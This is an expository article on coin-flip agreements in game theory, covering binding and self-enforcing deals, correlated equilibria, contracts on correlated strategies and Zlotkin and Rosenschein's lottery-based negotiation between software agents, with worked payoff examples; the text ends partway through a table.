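# Binding and self-enforcing agreements on coin-flip deals between agents

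## Games, joint actions and two kinds of agreement

A coin-flip deal is an agreement between two or more agents to let a random event they can all observe decide what each will do. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. These deals help when the agents want incompatible things and no compromise is available, or when the available compromise is worse for everyone than an even chance of getting their way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms for what these deals can achieve and when they hold.

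Two people own one car. Each wants it for the whole of Saturday, to drive in opposite directions, and half a day is no use to either. They agree to toss a coin, with the first person taking the car on heads and the second on tails. Both prefer this to a quarrel that leaves the car in the garage. The coin lands tails. The first person has the keys, and if she keeps the agreement, all she gets is a Saturday at home. Why should she hand them over?

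Perhaps a friend holds the keys and will give them to the winner, so the choice is no longer hers. In that case the agreement is *binding*: something other than the parties' later choices ensures that it is carried out, whatever the toss shows. Or perhaps handing over the keys is the best she can do, so long as the other person also keeps to the deal. Then the agreement is *self-enforcing*, and it needs no friend or court. Binding agreements can reach outcomes that self-enforcing ones cannot, at least when the parties meet only once, because the loser of the toss may do better by backing out.

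### Two small games

A game consists of a list of agents, a set of actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every *joint action*, which is a combination of one action per agent. A payoff is a number that measures how much an agent likes the result, counting everything it cares about, including any concern for the other side. Narahari (2012), in *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium*, uses two games that are enough for most of the theory of coin-flip deals. In both, two agents choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff, and the second is agent 2's.

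**Game A**

| | Agent 2 plays x2 | Agent 2 plays y2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays x1** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays y1** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 plays x2, agent 1 gets 2 from x1 and 6 from y1. If agent 2 plays y2, agent 1 gets 0 from x1 and 1 from y1. So y1 is better for agent 1 in either case, and by symmetry y2 is better for agent 2. The only stable result is (y1, y2), where each agent gets 1. It is a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The term is named after John Nash, who introduced the idea as "equilibrium points" for games with any finite number of players in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950).

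Game A is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had held back. If only one agent acts selfishly, each such outcome gives the agents a total of 6, compared with 4 when both hold back. Agents who could take turns being exploited would therefore average 3 each, rather than the 2 each they would get by both holding back.

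**Game B**

| | Agent 2 plays x2 | Agent 2 plays y2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays x1** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays y1** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Game B has two Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomises. At (x1, x2), agent 1 would drop from 5 to 4 by switching and agent 2 from 1 to 0. At (y1, y2), agent 1 would drop from 1 to 0 and agent 2 from 5 to 4. Agent 1 prefers the first equilibrium and agent 2 the second, and if each plays its action from the equilibrium it prefers, they end up at (x1, y2) and both get 0. The joint action (y1, x2) is a compromise that gives each agent 4 and has the largest total payoff in the table. It is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 5 by switching alone.

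### Correlated strategies and what they are worth

A *correlated strategy* is a probability distribution over joint actions. "Heads we play (x1, y2), tails we play (y1, x2)" is one, and it is the natural coin-flip deal for Game A. Its *expected payoff* to an agent is the average of that agent's payoffs, weighted by the probabilities. For a correlated strategy α that selects joint action s with probability α(s), the expected payoff to agent i is

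$$U_i(\alpha) = \sum_{s} \alpha(s)\,u_i(s)$$

In Game A the deal is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 to each agent. If each agent instead tossed its own coin to choose between x and y, all four cells would be equally likely, and each agent would average (2 + 0 + 6 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. The average is lower because separate coins sometimes produce (x1, x2) or (y1, y2), which a shared coin avoids. In Game B the natural deal is a toss between the two equilibria, which is also worth 3 to each agent, while separate fair coins give 2.5.

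Averaging payoffs is legitimate only if they are measured on the right scale. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gave the example of a man who knows that a coin flip tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. If the man's preferences over such prospects meet a few consistency conditions, there is a scale on which the value of the gamble is the average of the values of the two cars. Payoffs in this theory are numbers on that scale. An agent's dislike of risk is therefore already built into the numbers, and it would be a mistake to lower the 3 again because it comes from a gamble.

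Whether 3 is worth accepting depends on what an agent could get without the deal. Its *security level* is the expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Formally,

$$v_i = \min_{\tau_{-i}}\; \max_{s_i}\; U_i(s_i, \tau_{-i})$$

where the other agents choose the plan τ, possibly a randomised one, that hurts agent i most, and agent i answers with its best action. In Game A, agent 1 gets at least 1 by playing y1, and agent 2 can hold it to 1 by playing y2, so the security level is 1. The same holds for agent 2. In Game B the figure is again 1 for each: agent 1 secures it with y1 and agent 2 with x2.

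A correlated strategy is *individually rational* if it gives every agent at least its security level in expectation. In Game A, a contract to always play (x1, y2) is not individually rational, because agent 1 would get 0 and could get 1 without a contract. The toss between (x1, y2) and (y1, x2) easily meets the condition. An agent may still want more than its security level. In Game B, if agent 1 is confident that agent 2 will give way and play x2, it expects 5 without a deal and has little reason to accept a toss with an expected payoff of 3.

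### What makes an agreement binding

Textbooks traditionally divide games into cooperative and noncooperative. According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, a game is cooperative if the players can enter binding agreements beforehand, and noncooperative if the theory makes no allowance for anything that would enforce them. The labels are slightly misleading, because agents in a noncooperative game may still talk, plan and help one another as much as they like. Moreno and Wooders, in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, study games where players can communicate beforehand but cannot bind themselves, and they treat an agreement as a correlated strategy there too. An agreement to do one thing if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails can therefore have the same content in both settings, and differ only in what happens if someone would rather not comply.

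Narahari lists three reasons why enforcement may be missing: the enforcer may be unable to observe what the agents do, the available sanctions may be too weak, or the actions may involve inalienable rights, which nobody can sign away. The first is common in ordinary life. For example, a contract that calls for x1 is of little use if a judge cannot tell x1 from y1 afterwards.

### Three moments at which to judge a deal

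An agent can ask whether a deal is good for it before signing, after signing but before the toss, or after the toss. The toss in Game A shows how the answers can differ.

Before signing, each agent compares an expected payoff of 3 with the 1 it would get from the equilibrium (y1, y2), so both want the deal.

Suppose both agents have signed, nothing enforces the contract, and the coin has not yet landed. Agent 1 could privately decide to play y1 however the coin lands, while agent 2 keeps to the agreement. Agent 1 would then get 1 instead of 0 on heads, and 6 as planned on tails. That averages 3.5, against 3 for complying, so agent 1 has an incentive to break the agreement even before the coin lands.

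The coin toss determines which agent is tempted to break the agreement. If the coin lands heads, the agreement calls for (x1, y2). Agent 2 gets 6 and would get only 2 by switching, so it has no reason to switch. Agent 1 gets 0 but could get 1 by playing y1. If agent 1 *reneges*, meaning it breaks the agreement on its own, it gains 1 and agent 2 loses 5. Neither agent made a mistake by signing. The expected payoff of 3 was the average of 6 and 0, but after heads agent 1 gets 0 if it keeps the agreement.

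An agent that loses the toss does not always have a reason to renege. When the coin in Game B selects (y1, y2), agent 1 gets 1 instead of the 5 it might have had. But if agent 2 is going to play y2, switching to x1 would leave agent 1 with nothing. Agent 1 complies because the coin has picked an equilibrium, and the deal is self-enforcing at all three moments.

Some deals fall between these two. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a retrospective on Robert Aumann's work, presents an example by Moulin and Vial in which each agent has three actions and the only Nash equilibrium pays 3 to each. A device picks one of three joint actions with equal probability, and these pay (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7), an average of 4 each. Before the draw, each agent does better by committing to the device, because acting alone while the other commits pays at most 8/3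 on average. But if the agents can still change their actions once they know the result, the one due to receive 2 can get 4 by switching. The deal therefore holds only if the agents commit before the draw. Game theorists call a correlated strategy a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no agent expects to gain by refusing to commit to it before the draw. Game A's toss fails even this test, as the 3.5 showed.

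### A coin both agents see, or a private message

So far both agents have watched the same coin, and each has known the whole joint action before moving. They can also carry out a correlated strategy through a trusted mediator, who selects a joint action with the agreed probabilities and tells each agent only its own part as a recommendation. The mediator cannot force the agents to obey. A correlated strategy is a *correlated equilibrium* if each agent will obey when it expects the others to. In Roger Myerson's chapter *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, the test is that no other action would give an agent a higher expected payoff, given only the recommendation it has received.

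The mediator changes nothing for the toss between the two equilibria of Game B, because an agent told to play x1 can infer that the other was told x2, and so knows as much as if it had seen the coin. The mediator makes a difference once it includes the compromise (y1, x2), choosing (x1, x2), (y1, x2) and (y1, y2) with probability one third each. In Narahari's analysis, agent 1, when told x1, knows that agent 2 was told x2 and is willing to comply because it gets 5. When told y1, it considers x2 and y2 equally likely for agent 2. Complying then gives an expected payoff of (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, and switching to x1 gives (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5, so it gains nothing by disobeying. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, and each agent expects 10/3, a little more than the 3 available from the public toss.

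This plan would fail if the draw were public. Whenever (y1, x2) came up, agent 1 would know that agent 2 was about to play x2 and would deviate to get 5 instead of 4. Agent 2 would have the same incentive. Each agent follows its instructions because it doesn't know the other's. Keeping instructions private doesn't help in Game A, where y1 is better for agent 1 than x1 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1 will therefore disobey an instruction to play x1, regardless of what it believes about agent 2's message.

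Private messages also require someone to run the draw and keep it confidential, and the agents must trust that person to do both. Forges and Ray report that a vast majority of laboratory subjects invited to follow a mediator's recommendations do so, though it is hard to say which of several possible motives explains this. A coin-flip deal in the strict sense uses a public draw. All parties see the result, so the loser knows that it has lost and what it will give up by complying.

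### Where the ideas come from

Lotteries entered bargaining theory with Nash's *The Bargaining Problem*. He assumed that if two bargains are available, any gamble between them is too, and he remarked that two bargainers might fairly let chance decide which of them benefits. Three years later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) wrote that the agreement on a joint plan "should be assumed to be enforceable". Under that assumption, the loser of a coin flip cannot back out. In *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, Aumann (1974) first distinguished objective random devices such as coins, whose probabilities everyone agrees on, from subjective ones such as horse races, whose probabilities people may disagree on. His examples showed that even without an enforceable agreement, agents with partial private information about a common random event can do better than in any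 Nash equilibrium. Myerson's 1991 textbook on game theory then covered the two approaches in successive sections, first contracts on correlated strategies and then correlated equilibria.

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), the computer scientists Zlotkin and Rosenschein used this body of theory to design rules of negotiation for programs that different owners have built to pursue different goals. They drew on Nash, Aumann and Myerson but did not claim to add to game theory. They argued that the theory suits machines better than people because it treats a strategy as a complete set of rules adopted before play begins, which describes a program quite well but a person imperfectly. One of their examples is a married couple who share one car and both have to get to work. The best plan for either spouse alone is to take the car, and they cannot both do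 so, but the husband can drop his wife off and drive on, at some extra trouble to himself. Where no joint plan of this sort can satisfy both agents, Zlotkin and Rosenschein let them toss a coin.

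## Coin-flip deals in automated negotiation

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory, an agent is a program with a goal, and a goal is a set of states of the world that would satisfy it. The husband who wants to get to work reaches his goal in any state where he is at work, wherever the car ends up. Two agents change the world by carrying out a *joint plan*, in which each has a *role*, or share of the work. Each role has a cost, and the *worth* of a goal is the highest cost an agent would accept to reach it. If the plan achieves an agent's goal, the agent's utility is the worth of the goal minus the cost of its role. If the plan achieves only the other agent's goal, its utility is the negative of that cost. When the agents fail to agree, the world stays as it is and both get zero, so a deal is individually rational if neither agent's expected utility is negative.

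Most of the examples take place on a table with numbered slots, each of which can hold a stack of blocks. An agent can hold one block at a time, and it can either pick up the top block of a stack or put down the block it is holding. Each operation costs 1. Reversing a stack of two blocks takes a single agent eight operations, because it has to move both blocks to other slots and then bring them back in the opposite order. Two agents need only four between them, because each can pick up one block and they can then put the blocks back in reverse order.

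### Why a lottery can do the work of money

Suppose two plans would each satisfy both agents. One has roles costing 6 and 3, and the other has two roles costing 5 each. The unequal plan has the lower total cost, 9 against 10, but the agent with the role costing 6 would prefer the equal plan. If the agents had money, the one with the easier role could pay the other 1.5, leaving each with a cost of 4.5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the agents have no money, but they can toss a coin for the roles instead. Each then has an expected cost of 4.5, which is better than 5, although one of them will end up with the role costing 6.

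A weighted coin is useful when tasks cannot be divided. Two agents moving blocks cannot split a single block, so they often cannot share the actual cost in the proportion they would like. If they toss a weighted coin to decide who takes which role, they can share the *expected* cost in any proportion between the shares that the two roles carry. This requires that either agent can play either role at the same cost, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume. They also assume that designers build their agents to maximise expected utility, so an agent would prefer a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50.

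Promises of later favours could also serve as a kind of money. Zlotkin and Rosenschein rule them out by treating each negotiation as isolated, so an agent cannot commit itself to anything in a future negotiation, and nothing it does now affects how others will treat it later. They point out that promises also raise further questions. For example, an agent with no limit on its debts could keep settling old commitments by making new ones.

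Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume that commitments are binding. Designers build agents that keep their public commitments whatever their private preferences, and someone can monitor compliance "and if necessary" enforce it. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, wrote that contracts between self-interested agents had traditionally been binding in automated negotiation, even though a contract that looks profitable beforehand may not be profitable afterwards. They proposed letting a party leave for a set price. The assumption matters a great deal for Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents because they never have to worry about their reputation. If nobody enforces the deal, an agent that loses the toss has no later dealings to protect by keeping its word.

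### Tossing for the harder job

A *mixed deal* is a joint plan together with a lottery that decides which agent plays which role. The plan satisfies both agents whatever the outcome, so the lottery affects only who does more of the work.

In one example, a white block stands in slot 1, a black block in slot 2, and a stack of two grey blocks in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2 but not directly on the table. Agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, also not directly on the table. Either agent alone could reach its goal in two operations by putting its block on top of the other's. They can't both do this, because each needs the other's block to stay in place as a base. To satisfy both, the agents have to use the grey blocks as bases in slots 1 and 2. One agent lifts the black block and holds it. The other puts a grey block in slot 2, moves the white block onto it, and puts the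 second grey block in slot 1. The first agent then sets the black block down on top of that grey block. The agent that held the black block performs two operations, and the other performs six.

Agent 1's goal has a worth of 3 and agent 2's a worth of 6. Together they would spend up to 9 on a plan that costs 8, which leaves one unit of utility to share. If agent 1 gets the easy role with probability *p*, the expected utilities are

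$$U_1 = 3 - 2p - 6(1-p), \qquad U_2 = 6 - 6p - 2(1-p)$$

Many values of *p* give both agents a utility of zero or more, so they need a rule for choosing one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rule is to maximise the product of the two utilities. Nash showed that, under certain assumptions about which deals are available, this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions for a fair bargain. Two of these conditions are that agents in identical positions get the same utility, and that the outcome doesn't depend on whether an agent measures its payoffs in dollars or cents. Here the rule splits the spare unit equally, giving each agent ½. Agent 1 must therefore expect to spend 2.5, which happens when it gets the easy role with probability 7/8 and the hard one with probability 1/8.

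After the coin flip, the agent with the hard role wants to get out of the deal. Usually this is agent 2, which spends 6 to reach a goal worth 6 and ends with 0, while agent 1 ends with 1. If agent 2 ignored the result and quickly put the black block on the white one, it would spend 2 and end with 4, provided agent 1 did not interfere. One time in eight, agent 1 gets the hard role. It then spends 6 on a goal worth 3 and ends with −3, so it would do better by refusing to work. The agent with the easy role has no such reason to leave the deal, because it spends 2 on its goal, the same as it would in an empty world.

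In this example, the agent that cares more about its goal does more of the expected work, so each agent has a reason to pretend to care less. If agent 2 had claimed a worth of 5 and agent 1 had believed it, the same rule would have given agent 2 the easy role one time in four instead of one time in eight. Its true expected utility would have doubled from ½ to 1. If it had claimed less than 5, the declared worths would not have covered the cost of the plan, and there would have been no deal.

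### Tossing for the goal itself

Two agents can have goals that cannot both be met. If agent 1 wants the white block on the black one in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block on the white one in slot 1, no arrangement of the blocks will satisfy them both. The simplest solution is to toss a coin and let the winner pursue its goal alone while the loser does nothing.

The agents still have to settle how to weight the coin. Let *w* be the worth of an agent's goal and *c* the cost of achieving it alone. If agent 1 wins with probability *p*, its expected utility is *p*(*w*₁ − *c*₁), and agent 2's is (1 − *p*)(*w*₂ − *c*₂). The product of the two is

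$$(p - p^2)\,(w_1 - c_1)\,(w_2 - c_2)$$

The worths and costs appear only in the last two factors, which do not depend on *p*. If both factors are positive, the product is largest where *p* − *p*² is largest. The derivative of *p* − *p*² is 1 − 2*p*, which is zero at *p* = ½, so the agents agree on a fair coin, however unequal their worths and costs. The only exception is an agent whose goal the world already satisfies, which will let the negotiation fail because a toss could only make it worse off.

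A fair coin gives both agents the same chance of winning, even if one has more at stake. Suppose that winning would bring agent 1 a utility of 10 and agent 2 a utility of 2. A fair coin gives them 5 and 1 in expectation, a sum of 6. The sum would be 10 if agent 1 always won, but then agent 2 would get nothing and have no reason to take part. With money, agent 1 could take the prize and pay agent 2 half of its gain, leaving each with 5. A coin flip is therefore an imperfect substitute for payment, because half the time it gives the prize to the agent that values it less.

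The loser of a plain toss has no work to do, so it gains nothing by abandoning the deal, but it might still try to take the prize. In the two-block example, whichever agent moves first can put its own block on top in two operations, and the loser could do that as easily as the winner. Even this simplest deal therefore needs something to make the loser stand aside.

### Working together before the toss

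Agents with conflicting goals may still want some of the same things. In a *semi-cooperative deal*, they first work together to bring the world to an intermediate state that doesn't fully satisfy either agent. They then toss a coin, and the winner continues alone toward its own goal.

Suppose a block stands in slot 2. One agent wants it in slot 1 and the other wants it in slot 3, but both want the stack of two blocks in slot 4 reversed. Achieving its full goal is worth 12 to each agent. An agent working alone would incur a cost of 10, with 8 for reversing the stack and 2 for moving the single block. If the agents toss a coin at the outset, the winner gains 12 − 10 = 2 and the loser gains nothing, so each agent's expected utility is 1. If they reverse the stack together first, each incurs a cost of 2 before the toss, and the winner incurs another 2 to move the block. The winner then ends with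 8 and the loser with −2, so each agent's expected utility is 3.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein print this last figure as 4, but it should be 3. Their working, ½(12 − 2 − 2), counts the cost of the shared work only for the winner, although the loser has paid it too. Their general formula for a semi-cooperative deal subtracts that cost whether the agent wins or loses:

$$U_i = q_i\,\bigl(w_i - c(t \to G_i)\bigr) - c(J)_i$$

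Here *q* is the agent's chance of winning, *c*(*J*) is the cost of its role in the shared work, and *c*(*t* → *G*) is the cost of reaching its goal alone from the intermediate state. With the numbers above, this gives ½(12 − 2) − 2 = 3. When they return to the same blocks with a worth of 8, they get the correct figure of 1. That version also makes a stronger case for the deal, because the goal is worth 8 but would cost either agent 10 to reach alone, so neither could have achieved anything without the other.

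A larger example shows that agents may prefer a coin toss even when they could both have everything they want. Zlotkin and Rosenschein put five copies of the white and black block problem on one table and add two stacks that both agents want reversed. Achieving its goal alone would cost either agent 26, which is also what the goal is worth to it. A plan that fully satisfies both agents costs each of them 24 on average, for a utility of 2. Alternatively, they can reverse the two stacks together at a cost of 4 each and then toss a coin for the rest. The winner spends another 10 and ends with 26 − 4 − 10 = 12, while the loser ends with −4. The average utility is 4, twice that of the plan that fully satisfies both.

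The coin toss is better for the agents because satisfying both goals takes too many operations. Solving the five block problems for both agents takes 40 operations, while solving them for one agent takes 10. The second goal is worth only 26, less than the 30 extra operations needed to satisfy it. If each goal were worth more than 30, the agents would do better to satisfy both.

Neither agent has a reason to shirk before the toss, provided it expects the other to respect the result. In the example with worth 12, an agent expects 3 if both help with the stack before tossing, but only 1 if they skip the shared work and toss at once. After the shared work, the loser of the toss has spent 2. Walking away wouldn't recover the 2 or spare it any further work. But because of the shared work, it could now move the block to the slot it prefers by spending only 2 more, and it would end with 8 instead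 of −2 unless the winner moved the block back. An agent that loses after the shared work is therefore more tempted to break the deal than one that loses at the outset, which would still have to spend 10 to reach its goal.

### Working together after the toss

The *multi-plan deal* is the most ambitious kind of agreement in the theory. The agents prepare two joint plans, one for each agent's goal, and toss a coin to choose between them. Both agents then work on the winner's plan, although the loser gets nothing from it.

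Suppose slots 2 and 3 each hold a stack of two blocks. Agent 1 wants the stack in slot 3 reversed and the one in slot 2 left alone. Agent 2 wants the opposite. Each goal is worth 10, and an agent working alone would spend 8 to achieve it. The agents have no shared work before the toss, so a semi-cooperative deal is just a coin flip. The winner gets 10 − 8 = 2 and the loser gets 0, so each expects 1.

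If both agents help to reverse the winner's stack, however, the job costs only 2 each. The winner gets 10 − 2 = 8. The loser pays 2 for work on a goal that is not its own and gets −2. Each agent's expected utility is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 3$$

This is more than the 2 an agent would get if it had the table to itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that this is odd, since the agents share no goals and no step helps both, yet each is better off for the other's presence. In effect, each agent promises to help with the other's goal in exchange for help with its own, and the coin decides which of the promises they carry out.

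Suppose the coin has landed and agent 2 has lost. Agent 2 ends with −2 if it keeps its promise and 0 if it walks away. If it walks away, agent 1 can still reverse its stack alone, and it will, because the goal is worth 10 and the cost is 8. Agent 1 then ends with 2 instead of the 8 it would have had if agent 2 had kept its promise.

| | Winner | Loser | Expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
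| Plain toss, winner works alone | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-plan deal, loser helps | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Multi-plan deal, loser walks away | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the loser will walk away, the expected utility of the multi-plan deal falls from 3 to 1, the same as for a plain toss, because the deal's advantage depended on work that the loser would rather not do. By leaving, the loser avoids two operations but leaves the winner with six more. The winner then does eight operations alone, where the two agents together would have done four.

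This calculation assumes that the loser stops working once it has nothing left to gain, which is enough to make the deal collapse. The loser could also try to reverse its own stack or undo the winner's work, and then the winner might not get even 2.

The same thing happens at other worths. With a worth of *w*, each agent expects *w*/2 − 2 from a multi-plan deal that both keep. If losers walk away and *w* is at least 8, each expects (*w* − 8)/2, which is 2 less. If *w* is between 4 and 8, the deal is still worth having when the loser helps, but a winner left alone would not think its goal worth eight operations, so nobody would move a block.

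### What each new kind of deal adds

Zlotkin and Rosenschein arrange their deals in a hierarchy, where each kind includes the one before it. A fixed joint plan is a mixed deal whose lottery has a certain result. A mixed deal is a semi-cooperative deal in which the shared work already satisfies both agents, so the later coin toss doesn't matter. A semi-cooperative deal is a multi-plan deal in which both plans begin with the same shared work and end with the winner acting alone.

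If commitments are binding, agents can only gain from a larger choice of deals, since they can still pick any deal they had before. Without enforcement, the extra deals may add no value. In the example of the two stacks, the multi-plan deal raises each agent's expected utility from 1 to 3 by adding a promise to work after losing, which is the promise an agent has most reason to break. An agent that foresaw this would expect no help and value the deal at 1.

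A fair coin is also not always the right one when the loser may have to help the winner. The argument for ½ in a plain toss depended on the loser getting exactly zero. In a multi-plan deal the loser does some work, so the best odds depend on how much each agent says its goal is worth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show how an agent can exploit this. In a version of the two-stack example with a worth of 8, honest agents toss a fair coin and expect a gain of 2 each. Agent 1 then falsely claims that it would also accept a different arrangement, which it could reach alone with 6 units of work. This lowers the apparent worth of its goal to 6, but the joint plan that satisfies its claim with the least work is still the one it really wants.

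Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents respond by giving agent 1 a 4/7 chance of winning. Its real expected utility rises to about 2.57, while agent 2's falls to about 1.43. A 4/7 chance makes the two agents' apparent gains equal, but the product of those gains is largest at 13/24. The lie also benefits agent 1 at 13/24, where its real expected utility is about 2.33. An agent can therefore benefit from lying about its goal when the agents set the odds, even if the toss is perfectly random.

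### Compliance by assumption

Zlotkin and Rosenschein knew that a strategy that looks best at the start of a game may not look best later. They distinguish a Nash equilibrium from a *perfect equilibrium*, in which agents also can't gain by switching strategies at any later stage. They would normally want a perfect equilibrium, but because they design the rules, they think a Nash equilibrium is enough if they add rules that stop agents from deviating later, such as a penalty for breaking a public commitment. In the two-stack example, any penalty above 2 would keep the loser working, because leaving saves it only 2.

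They are more critical of a rival approach, in which designers give agents "social laws" to follow. They object that those agents obey only because they were built to, and that an agent might do better by breaking the laws while everyone else keeps them. But the same could be said of an agent that has lost the toss in a multi-plan deal. It would do better by breaking the deal while the winner kept to it, and without a penalty it helps only because its designer built it to keep commitments. They would presumably reply that public commitments can be monitored and enforced. That is reasonable where an enforcer exists, but it means that the extra 2 each agent expects depends on the enforcer as much as on the coin.

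Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledge the assumption when they compare their deals with correlated equilibrium, where agents must be willing to do their part without enforcement. They write that their own agents will follow the contract whatever the coin shows, even if doing so is "no longer rational". They leave it to future research to design negotiation rules that don't need this assumption.

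## What binding contracts on a coin toss can achieve

If contracts are enforced, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed, every agent carries out whatever it has signed, but the agents still have to want to sign. An agent that stays out can play the game as it likes, and whether it gains by staying out depends on what the others do without it. A coin-flip deal therefore also needs to specify what the others will do if an agent refuses to sign.

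### Signing as a move in the game

In the theory that Narahari takes from Myerson's textbook, a *contract* is a plan for each possible set of signers. With two agents, it covers the cases where both sign, only agent 1 signs, and only agent 2 signs. The agents decide independently whether to sign, so signing becomes an additional action in the game.

Take a *restraint contract* for Game A. If both agents sign, they play (x1, x2). If only one signs, that agent plays y. The game now has a third row and a third column:

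| | Agent 2 plays x2 | Agent 2 plays y2 | Agent 2 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays x1** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays y1** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 signs** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The bottom row is the same as the y1 row, except where both agents sign. Agent 1 therefore never loses by signing instead of playing y1, and it gains 1 if agent 2 signs too. Signing also beats x1 whatever agent 2 does. The same holds for agent 2, so both signing is an equilibrium, and each agent gets 2. The old equilibrium (y1, y2) is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to play y gets 1 whether it signs or plays y.

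A *coin contract* does better. If both agents sign, they toss a coin and play (x1, y2) on heads and (y1, x2) on tails. A sole signer again plays y. The table stays the same except for the bottom right cell, which is now (3, 3).

The clause about the sole signer is essential. If a signer had to follow the coin whether or not the other agent signed, agent 1 could refuse and always play y1, which is worth 3.5 to it, compared with 3 for signing. Under the actual clause, the sole signer plays y regardless of the coin, so an agent that refuses gets at most 1. This is why agents will sign a contract for Game A's toss even though the toss is not a coarse correlated equilibrium.

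### The payoffs within reach

On a graph, the pairs of expected payoffs from all correlated strategies in Game A fill a triangle with corners at (0, 6), (6, 0) and (1, 1). The payoffs from mutual restraint, (2, 2), lie inside it. No agent will sign a contract that gives it less than its security level of 1, so the payoffs both agents could accept fill a smaller triangle with corners at (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5).

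The outer edge of the smaller triangle, where the two payoffs add up to 6, consists of lotteries between (y1, x2) and (x1, y2). If the contract selects (y1, x2) with probability *p*, agent 1's expected payoff is 6*p* and agent 2's is 6(1 − *p*). Both can accept any *p* from 1/6 to 5/6. A fair coin gives (3, 3), the midpoint of the edge.

No fixed joint action gives both agents more than 2. They can do slightly better with separate coins. If each agent independently plays x with probability *q*, each expects 1 + 4*q* − 3*q*², which reaches its maximum of 7/3 at *q* = 2/3. To expect 3 each, the agents need a shared coin.

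In Game B, by contrast, agents with an enforcer don't need the coin. They can bind themselves to the compromise (y1, x2) and get 4 each, more than they could expect from the public toss or the mediator's private messages.

### Why every acceptable lottery has a contract

Game A's coin contract is one case of a general result. Agents can implement any individually rational correlated strategy by signing a contract in equilibrium.

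To prove it, let α be a correlated strategy that gives each agent *i* at least its security level *v*ᵢ. The contract says that if everyone signs, they carry out α. If everyone except agent *i* signs, the signers play the plan τ that holds agent *i* to *v*ᵢ. Such a plan exists by the definition of the security level. Now suppose agent *i* expects all the others to sign. If it signs too, it gets *U*ᵢ(α). If it refuses, even its best reply to the punishment gives it no more than that:

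$$\max_{s_i} U_i(s_i, \tau_{-i}) = v_i \le U_i(\alpha)$$

So agent *i* can do no better than sign. The same is true of every agent, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to sign. Conversely, no equilibrium of a signing game can give an agent less than its security level, because the agent could sign nothing and play the strategy that guarantees it that much. Freely signed contracts therefore reach exactly the individually rational payoffs.

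The result covers poor deals as well as good ones. In Game A, it applies both to a contract that gives each agent an expected payoff of 1.1 and to one that gives each agent 3. The proof covers only refusals by a single agent. With three or more agents, two might do better by refusing together, and the contract in the proof can specify anything for that case.

In some games, contracts add nothing. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, describe two drivers on a circular road with paid parking. An inspector starts at a random point, walks around the road, and tickets only the first driver found not to have paid. Suppose there are three places to park, paying costs 10 and a ticket costs 25. The drivers lose 20 in total if both pay, 25 if both evade, and 35 if only one evades. Any lottery that sometimes has a driver evade therefore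 gives at least one driver an expected loss above 10, and that driver would do better to refuse the deal and pay.

Yet paying is not always a driver's best choice. A driver who knew where the other was evading could take the next place on the inspector's route and face a ticket only one time in three, an expected loss of about 8.3. In game A, by contrast, y is best whatever the other agent does, but a contract can still triple both payoffs. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that contracts add nothing exactly when some joint action meets two conditions. Each agent can guarantee itself its payoff from that joint action by playing its part, and every other joint action gives a lower weighted total of the agents' payoffs, for some choice of weights.

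### Threats that hurt the punisher

In Game A, carrying out the threat against a refuser doesn't hurt a sole signer, who would want to play y anyway. Other threats do hurt the player who carries them out. Gavan (2025), in *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, studies two firms that sell the same good and choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and each unit costs 4 for firm 1 to make and 2 for firm 2. To hold firm 2 to zero profit, firm 1 has to produce 10 units, which brings the price down to 2. Firm 1 then loses 2 on each unit, or 20 in total.

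Under the general result, firm 1 can sign a contract containing this threat. If firm 2 also signs, firm 1 never has to carry out the threat. If firm 2 refuses, firm 1 will want to be released from the contract. But if firm 2 expects the enforcer to release firm 1, the threat won't deter firm 2 from refusing, so the contract must bind firm 1 even when firm 2 doesn't sign.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg note that the agents can sustain fewer outcomes if the punishers must also find the punishment acceptable. One common requirement, which goes back to Friedman (1971), is that the others respond to a deviation by playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the duopoly's equilibrium, Firm 1 produces 2 units and makes a profit of 4, while Firm 2 produces 4 units and makes 16. Firm 2 would get 16 by refusing, so it would sign only a contract that gave it at least that much, whereas under the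 flooding threat it would accept anything above zero. In Game A the requirement changes nothing, because the harshest punishment leads to the Nash equilibrium (y1, y2).

### Choosing among contracts

Suppose the restraint contract and the coin contract are both available in Game A, and each agent can sign only one. If the agents sign different contracts, each contract has only one signer, so both agents play y.

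| | Agent 2 signs restraint | Agent 2 signs coin |
|---|---|---|
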